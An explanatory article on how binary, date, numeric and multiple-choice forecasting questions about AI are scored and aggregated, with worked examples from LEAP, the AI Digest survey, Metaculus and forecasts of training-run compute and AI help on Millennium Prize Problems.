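# Choosing binary, date, numeric and multiple-choice formats for AI forecasting questions

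## What the four question formats ask for, and how answers are scored

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters reply with probabilities. Later, somebody checks what happened and resolves the question by declaring the answer under those rules. A formula then scores each forecast. Questions about artificial intelligence (AI) have covered how well models will do on a test, how much money their makers will earn and when machines will match human experts.

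A binary question resolves yes or no, and the forecaster answers with one probability. A numeric question resolves to a number, and the forecaster gives a probability distribution or a few points on one. A date question asks when an event will happen, and the forecaster gives a distribution over dates. A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of options, exactly one of which will turn out correct, and the forecaster divides 100% among them. Question writers can often ask about the same topic in any of the four formats, but the format determines which parts of a belief forecasters report and which mistakes lower their scores.

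Three projects have put AI questions to large groups and published the answers. The oldest is Metaculus, an online platform founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Metaculus collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters, combines them into a "Community Prediction" and scores the forecasts. It is not a prediction market, because nobody buys or sells anything.

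The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a roughly monthly survey of five or six questions, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members are 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the US public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute pays them and adds prizes for accuracy. The panel began in June 2025 and was still running in 2026, when the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covered its tenth round.

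The 2025 AI Digest survey was smaller, with 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). They answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, and could skip any question. The questions covered benchmark scores, the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models, AI company revenue and public concern, all for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and that half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so their errors are poor evidence of what a typical expert would have got wrong. The survey is useful because nearly all its questions now have answers. Its organisers ran it again for 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

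### One belief, four questions

A hypothetical forecaster is estimating the cost of the most expensive AI training run (the long computation that produces a model) that anyone finishes in 2027. The forecaster sees a 50% chance that it will cost more than $4 billion, a 25% chance that it will cost less than $2 billion, and a 25% chance that it will cost more than $8 billion. The forecaster's full probability distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of cost takes up the same length.

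| Format | Question | This forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Will the most expensive run finished in 2027 cost at least $10 billion? | 19% |
| Numeric | How much will the most expensive run finished in 2027 cost? | The whole curve, centred on $4 billion |
| Date | When will anyone first finish a run costing at least $10 billion? | 19% by the end of 2027, if nobody gets there earlier; later years need further beliefs |
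| Multiple-choice | In which band will the cost of the most expensive run finished in 2027 fall? | Under $1 billion: 9%; $1 billion to under $4 billion: 41%; $4 billion to under $10 billion: 31%; $10 billion or more: 19% |

The binary version keeps very little of the forecast. A reader who sees only "19%" cannot tell whether the other 81% of the probability sits just under $10 billion or around $500 million. The resolution is just as coarse, since a $9.9 billion run and a $100 million run both produce a No. The probability also depends heavily on the threshold the question writer chooses. At $1 billion, the same forecaster with the same beliefs would answer 91%.

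A reader can use the numeric answer to work out the binary answer for any threshold and the multiple-choice answer for any set of bands, but can't recover the numeric answer from either. The numeric version covers only 2027, so it gives no forecast for other years.

In the date question, the cost is fixed and the year varies. A belief about 2027 gives only one point on the distribution the question needs. The forecaster also has to estimate the probabilities for 2028, 2029 and later years, and the chance that nobody ever spends that much on one run. The question resolves when a run first reaches the fixed cost, whether that run cost $10 billion or $40 billion.

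The bands in the multiple-choice version preserve only three points of the curve, not its shape between them. In the top band, $11 billion and $100 billion count as the same outcome. This makes multiple choice a rough substitute for a numeric question when the quantity is something like cost. The format is better suited to outcomes that aren't naturally expressed as numbers. Metaculus gives the example "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", a choice among scenarios. Where several outcomes could all come true, Metaculus recommends a question group, a set of separate questions on one page. Each question gets its own score, and the probabilities need not add up to 100%.

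### Three ways to describe a distribution

The cumulative distribution gives the probability that the outcome is at or below a given value. For the forecaster above, that probability is 25% at $2 billion, 50% at $4 billion and 81% at $10 billion.

To find a quantile, you read the same curve in the other direction, from a probability to a value. The 25% quantile is $2 billion, the 50% quantile, or median, is $4 billion, and the 75% quantile is $8 billion. LEAP usually asks for only these three quantiles. Forecasters can answer quickly, but half of the probability lies outside the range they give, and their answers don't show how far it extends. Murphy and colleagues estimate this by fitting a standard curve to each person's three numbers, and they warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

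Density is probability per unit along the question's axis. The forecaster puts 25% of the probability between $2 billion and $4 billion, an average density of 12.5% per billion. The 25% between $4 billion and $8 billion covers a range twice as wide, so the average density there is half as high. The density at exactly $6 billion is about 6% per billion.

Density depends on the unit of length, and Metaculus uses the width of the question's range as its unit. If the range runs from $0 to $20 billion, a density of 6% per billion becomes 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. A forecaster who knows nothing can spread probability evenly across the range, which gives a density of 1 everywhere, so a density of 1.2 at the true answer is slightly better than that.

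### Scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. If that number were the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, forecasters would get the most points by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while 5% scores 0.80 and 0% scores even higher.

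A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Log score, Brier score and CRPS are all proper. Propriety doesn't cover how an organiser uses the scores. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few places can again give forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

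log score = ln(p)

Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The 19% forecast above scores ln(0.81) = −0.21 if the question resolves No and ln(0.19) = −1.66 if it resolves Yes. On the die, the honest 17% now averages −0.45, better than the 5% answer's −0.54. The rule heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 when right and loses 2.3 when wrong, and a forecaster who gave 0% to the actual outcome scores minus infinity.

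With a numeric or date question, any exact value has probability zero, so density takes the place of probability:

log score = ln(density at the outcome)

If the run costs $6 billion, where the forecaster's density is 1.2, the score is ln(1.2) = 0.18. This version of the score can be positive because densities can exceed 1.

The Brier score applies to binary questions and is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

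Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The 19% forecast scores 0.19² ≈ 0.04 if the answer is No and 0.81² ≈ 0.66 if it is Yes. The worst possible score is 1, so the Brier score penalizes confident wrong forecasts much less than the log score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. LEAP uses the Brier score for its probability questions.

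CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the same idea to a whole distribution. Write F(x) for the forecaster's cumulative distribution and H(x) for the actual one, which is 0 below the true value and 1 from there upward. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

A lower CRPS is again better. F(x) is in effect the forecaster's answer to the binary question "will the cost be at or below x?", and the squared gap at x is the Brier score on that question. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly from $0 to $12 billion and the run costs $6 billion, the CRPS is $1 billion. A forecaster who put all their probability on exactly $5 billion would get the same score, because the CRPS for a single figure is the difference between that figure and the actual cost.

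The log score and CRPS treat near misses differently. The log score depends only on the density at the exact outcome, so a forecaster gets no credit for probability placed close by. CRPS penalizes probability placed $1 billion from the outcome less than probability placed $10 billion away. CRPS is also measured in the question's own units, here billions of dollars, so scores are awkward to add up across questions about different things.

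LEAP's three quantiles do not make a full distribution, so its organisers score each quantile separately. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.25 times the gap if the outcome is above it and 0.75 times the gap if the outcome is below. For the 75% quantile the weights swap, and for the median both are 0.5. If the quantiles are $2, $4 and $8 billion and the outcome is $6 billion, the penalties are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. This rule is also proper, and averaging the penalty over every quantile from 0% to 100% and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

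On some LEAP questions, forecasters give only a single number, which the organisers score by squared error. The best answer under that rule is the mean of the forecaster's probability distribution, not the median, and the two can be far apart when the distribution is lopsided. The forecaster above has a median of $4 billion but a mean of about $6.8 billion, because the small chance of a gigantic run pulls the mean up.

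### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Raw log scores on binary questions are never positive, which forecasters find confusing, so Metaculus rescales them in two ways.

The baseline score measures a forecast against one that spreads probability evenly. The formulas in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* are:

- Binary: 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2
- Multiple-choice with N options: 100 × (ln p − ln(1/N)) / ln N
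- Numeric and date: 100 × (ln density − ln b) / 2

An even spread scores 0 in each case. A perfect answer to a binary or multiple-choice question scores 100. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 for numeric and date questions solely to make average scores roughly match those on binary questions, based on past data. The constant b is 1 when both ends of the range are closed, meaning that forecasters may not place probability beyond them. It falls to 0.95 with one open end and to 0.9 with two, because the even spread then places 5% of the probability beyond each open end.

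The invented forecaster shows how much these numbers depend on the format. With a numeric range from $0 to $20 billion and an open upper end, the baseline scores for two possible outcomes would be about as follows.

| Format | Run costs $6 billion | Run costs $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Binary (at least $10 billion?) | +70 | −140 |
| Multiple-choice (four bands) | +16 | −20 |
| Numeric | +12 | −48 |

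Every row uses the same belief. The binary scores vary most because they are always measured against a 50% forecast, even when one answer is much more likely than the other. When the cost probably won't reach the threshold, a forecaster who says so will usually beat the 50% forecast, but will score much worse than it if the cost does reach the threshold.

The peer score compares a forecaster with the other people on the question instead of with an even spread. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and everyone else's. If three people give 5%, 19% and 50% to the $10 billion question and it resolves No, their peer scores are +40, +16 and −56. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, and a positive score means the forecaster beat the others on average, whether the question was easy or hard.

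Both scores would be unbounded without limits on what people can enter. Metaculus accepts binary forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, and keeps densities between 0.01 and about 35. Behind the sliders, Metaculus stores a numeric or date forecast as 201 values of the cumulative distribution, and each value must exceed the one before by at least 0.00005, which is the 0.01 floor in another form. The limits produce these extremes:

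| | Best baseline | Worst baseline | Best and worst peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | +99.9 | −897 | ±691 |
| Multiple-choice (8 options) | +99.9 | −232 | ±691 |
| Numeric and date | +183 | −230 | ±408 |

The ±408 is half of what the peer formula gives for densities of 35 and 0.01, so Metaculus evidently divides by 2 there as well. A confident mistake on a binary question can lose almost four times as many baseline points as the worst possible numeric forecast. When the outcome falls beyond an open end of the range, there is no density to use, so Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster placed beyond that end as if the question were binary.

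Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, counting 0 for any period before the first forecast. It also counts 0 for the period between an early resolution and the scheduled close, so a forecaster can be right and still score very few points. It does this because a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes, which could otherwise reward forecasts that are too high early on. In Metaculus's example, a worker has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If scoring stopped when the worker was fired, the honest forecaster would expect +36 and a cynic who entered 99% for the first week would expect +68. With the zeros counted, the honest forecaster would expect +56 and the cynic +48. Some tournaments avoid this problem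 by using a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one set moment.

### How separate forecasts become one

Metaculus combines forecasts by a different rule in each format, and in the Community Prediction it gives recent forecasts more weight. For binary questions, it takes the median. With equal weights, forecasts of 5%, 19% and 50% combine to 19%, and the result would be the same if the highest forecast were 95%.

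For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and then rescales the results to total 100%. Rescaling can change the numbers a lot. If three people split their probability over three options as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20, 20 and 10. These total 50, so the published figures are 40%, 40% and 20%.

For numeric questions, Metaculus uses a linear pool, which averages the forecasters' probabilities at each value. Suppose one person spreads their probability for the cost of the training run evenly between $2 billion and $4 billion, and another spreads theirs evenly between $10 billion and $14 billion. The linear pool puts half the probability in each range and none in the gap. The main alternative, quantile averaging, takes the mean of the forecasters' values at each quantile. Here it would give an even spread from $6 billion to $9 billion, a range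 both people had ruled out. The linear pool preserves their disagreement but produces a very wide forecast.

LEAP's headline figures are simpler. Each expert states a median, and Murphy and colleagues report the median of those medians, after weighting the experts to resemble the population they invited. This figure is the middle expert's central guess and doesn't show how unsure anyone is. To show that uncertainty, they also combine the curves fitted to each expert's quantiles into a linear pool. When respondents divide 100% among scenarios, Murphy and colleagues report the average for each scenario, and these averages add up to 100% without rescaling.

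## A yes-or-no question: will AI help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By the summer of 2025 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved. In LEAP's second survey, Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Each deadline is a separate binary question, so every expert gave three probabilities.

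| Deadline | A quarter of experts gave at most | Median expert | A quarter gave at least | A tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| December 31, 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| December 31, 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The 60% for 2040 in the paper's abstract is a poor summary of the panel. A quarter of the experts put the chance of success by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

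The experts' written reasons explain some of the gap. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. One of them quoted CMI's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. The two groups also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Optimists tended to count anything that really sped up human work, while pessimists applied the stricter wording in the question's detailed criteria. Some of the gap between 30% and 81% therefore reflects disagreement about what the question meant, and readers can't tell how much from the probabilities alone.

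### The proofs arrived in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found it, directed by the company's mathematicians. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

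AI had therefore helped solve two of the problems 14 years before the last deadline. It is less clear whether LEAP's questions have been answered, because a Yes requires credible reports by CMI that AI found a solution, or that humans found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports, the answer is No.

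The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), CMI called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation.

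On a generous reading, that statement is already a credible report, and all three questions can resolve Yes. On a strict reading, nothing counts until CMI has accepted a solution under its prize rules. The 2027 question must then resolve No, because the two-year wait from September 2026 ends in September 2028. The 2030 question could go either way, since CMI took more than seven years after publication to award the Poincaré prize, and a similar delay would run past the end of 2033. Only the 2040 question looks set to resolve Yes on both readings.

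At least one forecaster anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who is also a coauthor of the LEAP paper, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three deadlines. He took the strict reading and judged that the two-year rule all but excluded 2027, whatever happened in mathematics. If the strict reading holds, his 2% earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and an expert who gave 44.5% gets 0.20. On the generous reading, he gets 0.96 and the other expert 0.31. Because a binary question has only two possible answers, a dispute over paperwork can change the scores this much even though the proofs are the same.

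### Scoring the 2040 forecasts

The scores below are for the 2040 question, with the scores for a No alongside.

| Forecast | Brier if Yes | Log score if Yes | Brier if No | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 81% | 0.04 | −0.21 | 0.66 | −1.66 |

If the question resolves Yes, the Brier score of the expert at 30% will be about three times as bad as the median expert's and nearly 14 times as bad as that of the expert at 81%. This is little evidence about who forecasts well, because one question can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 60% on ten unrelated questions, about four should resolve No.

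The score also doesn't reflect when the event happened. Suppose two forecasters both say 60% for 2040. One expects the breakthrough in 2027 and thinks that if it hasn't come by then, it probably won't come for decades. The other expects it in 2039. The first was off by about a year and the second by 13, yet each gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of −0.51.

Asking about more deadlines would separate the two forecasters. Suppose the early forecaster gives 55%, 57% and 60% for LEAP's three dates, and the late one gives 1%, 2% and 60%. If all three questions resolve Yes, the early forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.18 and the late one 0.70. LEAP's three dates therefore recover some of the timing information that a single date loses. The experts' medians imply roughly a 10% chance of success by the end of 2027, another 10% in the three years after that, 40% between 2031 and 2040,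 and 40% later or never. These figures are rough because the median expert at one date need not be the median expert at another. They also don't show how the 40% is spread between 2031 and 2040, which a date question would. On Metaculus' *when will ai solve a millennium problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a combined median of December 2035. That question set a harder test, requiring AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

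A yes-or-no question also doesn't record how many problems AI helps solve, just as it doesn't record when. AI helped solve two of the six open problems within eleven weeks, but the question would have resolved the same way after one. A forecaster who expected a single lucky success and one who expected AI to help solve all six could both have answered 60%.

### Why an early Yes earns few points on Metaculus

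LEAP scores a forecast made at one moment, in a survey. When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts zeros for the time after the resolution. It calls this "score truncation", and it drastically affects scores on questions with distant deadlines.

Suppose Metaculus had opened the 2040 question on July 1, 2025, planned to close it on December 31, 2040, and resolved it Yes on the day of the Riemann announcement. The question would have been open for 507 of its planned 5,662 days, so each forecaster would keep 9% of their score.

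| Forecast held from the first day | Baseline score while the question was live | Final baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −74 | −6.6 |
| 60% | +26 | +2.4 |
| 81% | +70 | +6.2 |
| 99.9% | +99.9 | +8.9 |

Even a forecaster who was nearly certain from the start, and right, would finish with 9 points out of a possible 100. The rule shrinks losses by the same factor, but that matters little to someone at 99.9%, who doesn't expect to lose points.

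Despite looking unfair, the zeros are needed because forecasters would otherwise gain by starting too high, as the cynic did in the example of the worker who might be fired.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15-year question a 10% chance of resolving Yes after 18 months, a 50% chance of resolving Yes at the end and a 40% chance of resolving No at the end. The honest forecast for the first 18 months is 60%, the total chance of Yes.

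Without the zeros, those 18 months make up the whole score if the Yes comes early, but only a tenth of it if the question runs to the end. When the forecaster works out what to expect from the opening forecast, the two answers carry these weights:

- Yes: 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.15
- No: 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04

The log score is best, on average, when the forecast equals the share of the total weight on Yes, which here is 0.15 / 0.19, or 79%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% would therefore do best by entering 79%. With the zeros, the first 18 months count for a tenth of the score in every case, so the weights become 0.06 on Yes and 0.04 on No, and the best entry is 60% again.

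Metaculus makes the same point by treating each day of a question as, in effect, a separate question whose weight the organiser has to set in advance. Stopping the average at an early Yes gives the days before it extra weight once their outcome is known.

The resolution date matters as much as the rule. If Metaculus had instead waited for CMI to accept a proof, and that took until the end of 2033, 55% of the question's life would count. A forecaster who held 60% until the Riemann announcement and 99% from then on would finish with about +48. Only 2 of those points would come from the period before the proof, when the outcome was still uncertain. The forecaster would earn the rest by following the news.

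### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey asked binary questions about risks that were already rated on a scale. OpenAI's 2023 preparedness framework, its policy for tracking severe dangers from its models, rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The survey asked whether each rating would go up a level by the end of 2025. The forecasts and outcomes come from Epoch AI, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

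| Risk | Increase in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Lapsed | None |

The median forecasts' three scores average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have averaged by answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the CBRN question alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total penalty.

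The format also left a good deal unrecorded. Here are two invented respondents' beliefs about where the cybersecurity rating would end the year:

| Level | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 40% |
| Medium | 55% | 20% |
| High | 4% | 30% |
| Critical | 1% | 10% |

Both forecasters answer 60% when asked whether the rating will rise, although the second thinks a critical rating is ten times as likely as the first does. If the rating ends at medium, both get a log score of −0.51 on the binary question. If the survey had offered the four levels as ordered options, the first would have scored −0.60 and the second −1.61.

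The threshold also differed between the risks. Cybersecurity started at low and CBRN at medium, so the 60% and the 30% refer to different risk levels. These figures don't show that respondents worried more about hacking than about biological weapons, because the survey had no question about how likely cybersecurity was to reach high.

A model would qualify for a high CBRN rating if it either let an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningfully better help to people with only basic training. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats were a long way off, and Epoch AI agrees with them. They were wrong about the second condition, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. Because respondents could enter only one number for both conditions, the low forecasts look like a single mistake about dangerous models in general, even when the respondent was right about novel threats.

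Persuasion has no score because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. All four questions depended on how OpenAI would rate its models' risk as well as on what the models could do. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher risk, a problem that more answer options would not have solved.

### Percentages and odds

A single probability can also depend on how the organiser asks for it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an example from a survey on existential risk that the institute published in 2023. The survey asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the probabilities of events such as a lightning strike as examples, the median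 was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

The odds version changed both the form of the answer and the examples beside it, so we can't tell from these two medians which change mattered more. Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, because someone who thinks in whole percentages has nothing to write between 0% and 1%, and 1% is already 150,000 times 1 in 15 million. The examples may also have pulled answers down towards the odds of a lightning strike.

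Bouchard took the result as proof that wording can bias LEAP's answers too. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, replied that it shows a difficulty with measuring very low probabilities, a narrower problem than framing in general. Murphy's argument is stronger for the Millennium question. The extinction result gives no reason to think that the experts' 60% would have become one in a million if LEAP had asked for odds. The problem is serious for questions about rare catastrophes, and scoring does little to fix it. If humanity survives to 2100, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and the 1-in-15-million forecast gets practically 0, a difference too small to notice among the scores on ordinary questions. Metaculus couldn't record the lower forecast, because its minimum of 0.1% is 15,000 times higher.

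### When one probability is enough

Binary questions remain popular because they are quick to answer, easy to score, and usable for events that have no natural number attached. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and its numeric questions usually need three quantiles for every date, while a binary question needs one probability. Scoring a binary forecast takes one subtraction and one squaring.

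A distant deadline can make a question less sensitive to how the breakthrough is dated. The 2040 question should resolve Yes whether one dates the breakthrough to September 2026, November 2026 or the day the Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize. A date question would have to use one of those dates, and the choice would affect forecasters' scores.

Binary answers are also close to the form in which people make decisions. Suppose a university mathematics department can spend $200,000 now on reorganising its doctoral programme, and the work will save it $1 million if AI helps solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2030 and nothing otherwise. The spending pays off on average if the probability is above 200,000 / 1,000,000, or 20%. The department only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 20%, not how it is distributed over dates or the number of problems solved. In 2025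 the median expert's forecast was almost exactly 20%, with a quarter of the panel at 10% or less and another quarter at 50% or more. The survey would have been less useful to a department with the same choice and a 2033 deadline, because the medians showed only that the probability was between 20% and 60%.

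## A number on a logarithmic scale: the compute and cost of the largest training run

The writer of a numeric question doesn't have to choose a threshold, but does have to choose an axis. A linear axis, which gives every dollar or percentage point the same length, works well enough for most quantities but badly for the size of the largest AI training run. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a run, grew more than 400-fold for the largest runs in under five years, and forecasters looking further ahead give ranges that span a factor of a hundred or more.

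### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and debated them in teams. Question 46 asked what the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost, with separate forecasts for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Participants gave 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for each date. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million. Their typical 5% and 95% quantiles were $10 million and $70 million.

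The central forecast was out of date within months. The tournament's experts gave a median of $60 million for the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares this with an Epoch AI estimate of the same amount for 2023.

The long-range forecasts look stranger now. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' medians implied that spending would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. That is about three doublings, so they expected spending to rise from $35 million to roughly $300 million by the middle of the century.

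Some teams noted in their written reasons that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Forecasters reached low numbers by applying a modest multiplier to that figure, and high numbers by asking how much a large company or a national mega-project could spend. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had used the second method in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which projected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and a doubling of spending every 2.5 years after that. By 2022, Cotra thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was a little less likely.

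Compounding makes a large difference even over a short period. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that costs had grown about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) up to July 2022. At that rate, $10 million in mid-2022 becomes about $170 million by the end of 2024. The estimate wasn't specific to the most expensive run, so it didn't directly answer question 46, but it shows how little growth a "modest multiplier" allowed for.

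The disagreement also matters for Cotra's report, which modelled when developers could afford enough compute to train AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's median date for such AI was 2050, and Hadshar found that the superforecasters' inputs would move it to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of that gap than any other input.

The question's wording also allowed very different answers. It counted unreleased models, and Cotra guessed that the biggest unreleased runs used two to eight times as much compute as the published ones. Cotra also thought that large companies pay a half to a third of the usual rental price for chips. Either factor could shift an answer by more than the gap between $35 million and $60 million.

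### Metaculus's questions and the outcomes so far

The tournament also covered the computing power used in training, which Metaculus had been asking about since January 2021. Its question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) drew 77 forecasters before it closed in March 2025. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64×10¹⁹ operations. The question covers several dates, and three have resolved.

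| | PetaFLOPS-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date: 25% quantile | 7,718 | 6.7×10²³ |
| Earliest date: median | 16,980 | 1.5×10²⁴ |
| Earliest date: 75% quantile | 37,330 | 3.2×10²⁴ |
| Earliest date: outcome | 13,500 | 1.2×10²⁴ |
| Second date: outcome | 31,700 | 2.7×10²⁴ |
| Third date: outcome | 321,000 | 2.8×10²⁵ |
| Later date, unresolved: 25% quantile | 7.02 million | 6.1×10²⁶ |
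| Later date, unresolved: median | 71.9 million | 6.2×10²⁷ |
| Later date, unresolved: 75% quantile | 1.1 billion | 9.5×10²⁸ |

The forecast for the earliest date did well, with the outcome slightly below its median. The unresolved forecast is far less certain, with a 75% quantile 157 times its 25% quantile.

Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ operations to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. By September 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, already close to the 25% quantile for the unresolved date. The Grok 4 figure appears in the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a binary question about whether any run will reach 10²⁷ operations before June 1, 2027. The question resolves on developers' own statements if there are any, and otherwise on Epoch AI's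 estimates.

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) uses dollars as its unit and had only 25 forecasters. One of its years has resolved, at $178 million. The median forecast for that year was $127.7 million, with quartiles of about $60 million and $214 million. For two later years the medians are $379 million and $873 million, both above what the superforecasters of 2022 expected for 2050. For a third, the median is given only as "more than $1 billion" because the range stops there.

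Exponents are easy to misread in questions like these. In a question about stolen or leaked models, Metaculus labels one threshold "10e26". In computer notation that means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷, but many readers will take it for 10²⁶ and base their forecast on a training run one-tenth the size.

### How a logarithmic axis works

A logarithmic axis places each value according to its exponent. If the axis runs from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ operations, the position of a value x, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, is

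position = (log₁₀ x − 24) / 6

The midpoint of the logarithmic axis is 10²⁷, whereas a linear axis with the same ends would have its midpoint at about 5×10²⁹. A doubling of compute covers 5% of the logarithmic axis, wherever it starts. Changing the unit from operations to petaFLOPS-days changes the labels but not the distances between points.

The choice of axis changes the shape of the density curve, but not the quantiles or the probability of any range of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs form a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, centred on 10²⁷ with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. On a linear axis, the same beliefs peak at about 5×10²⁴ instead of 10²⁷, because the smaller values are squeezed into a much shorter stretch. The mean is 1.4×10²⁸. The "single most likely value" can therefore differ by a factor of 200 depending on the axis, while the median, which the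 outcome is equally likely to be above or below, is 10²⁷ on both.

### When a quantity needs one

The clearest sign that a quantity belongs on a logarithmic scale is that it grows by ratios. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, measured that rate from 2010 to May 2024. Such steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, whereas on a linear axis it stays near the bottom for years and then rises steeply.

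When the annual growth rate is uncertain, future compute is uncertain by a multiplicative factor. From 5×10²⁶ operations in 2025, the largest training run would reach 1.6×10²⁸ by 2030 if it doubled every year, and 1.6×10³⁰ if it grew fivefold every year. On a linear axis long enough to include the second figure, the first would fall in the bottom 1%.

The quantity also has to be strictly positive, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The largest training run meets that condition easily.

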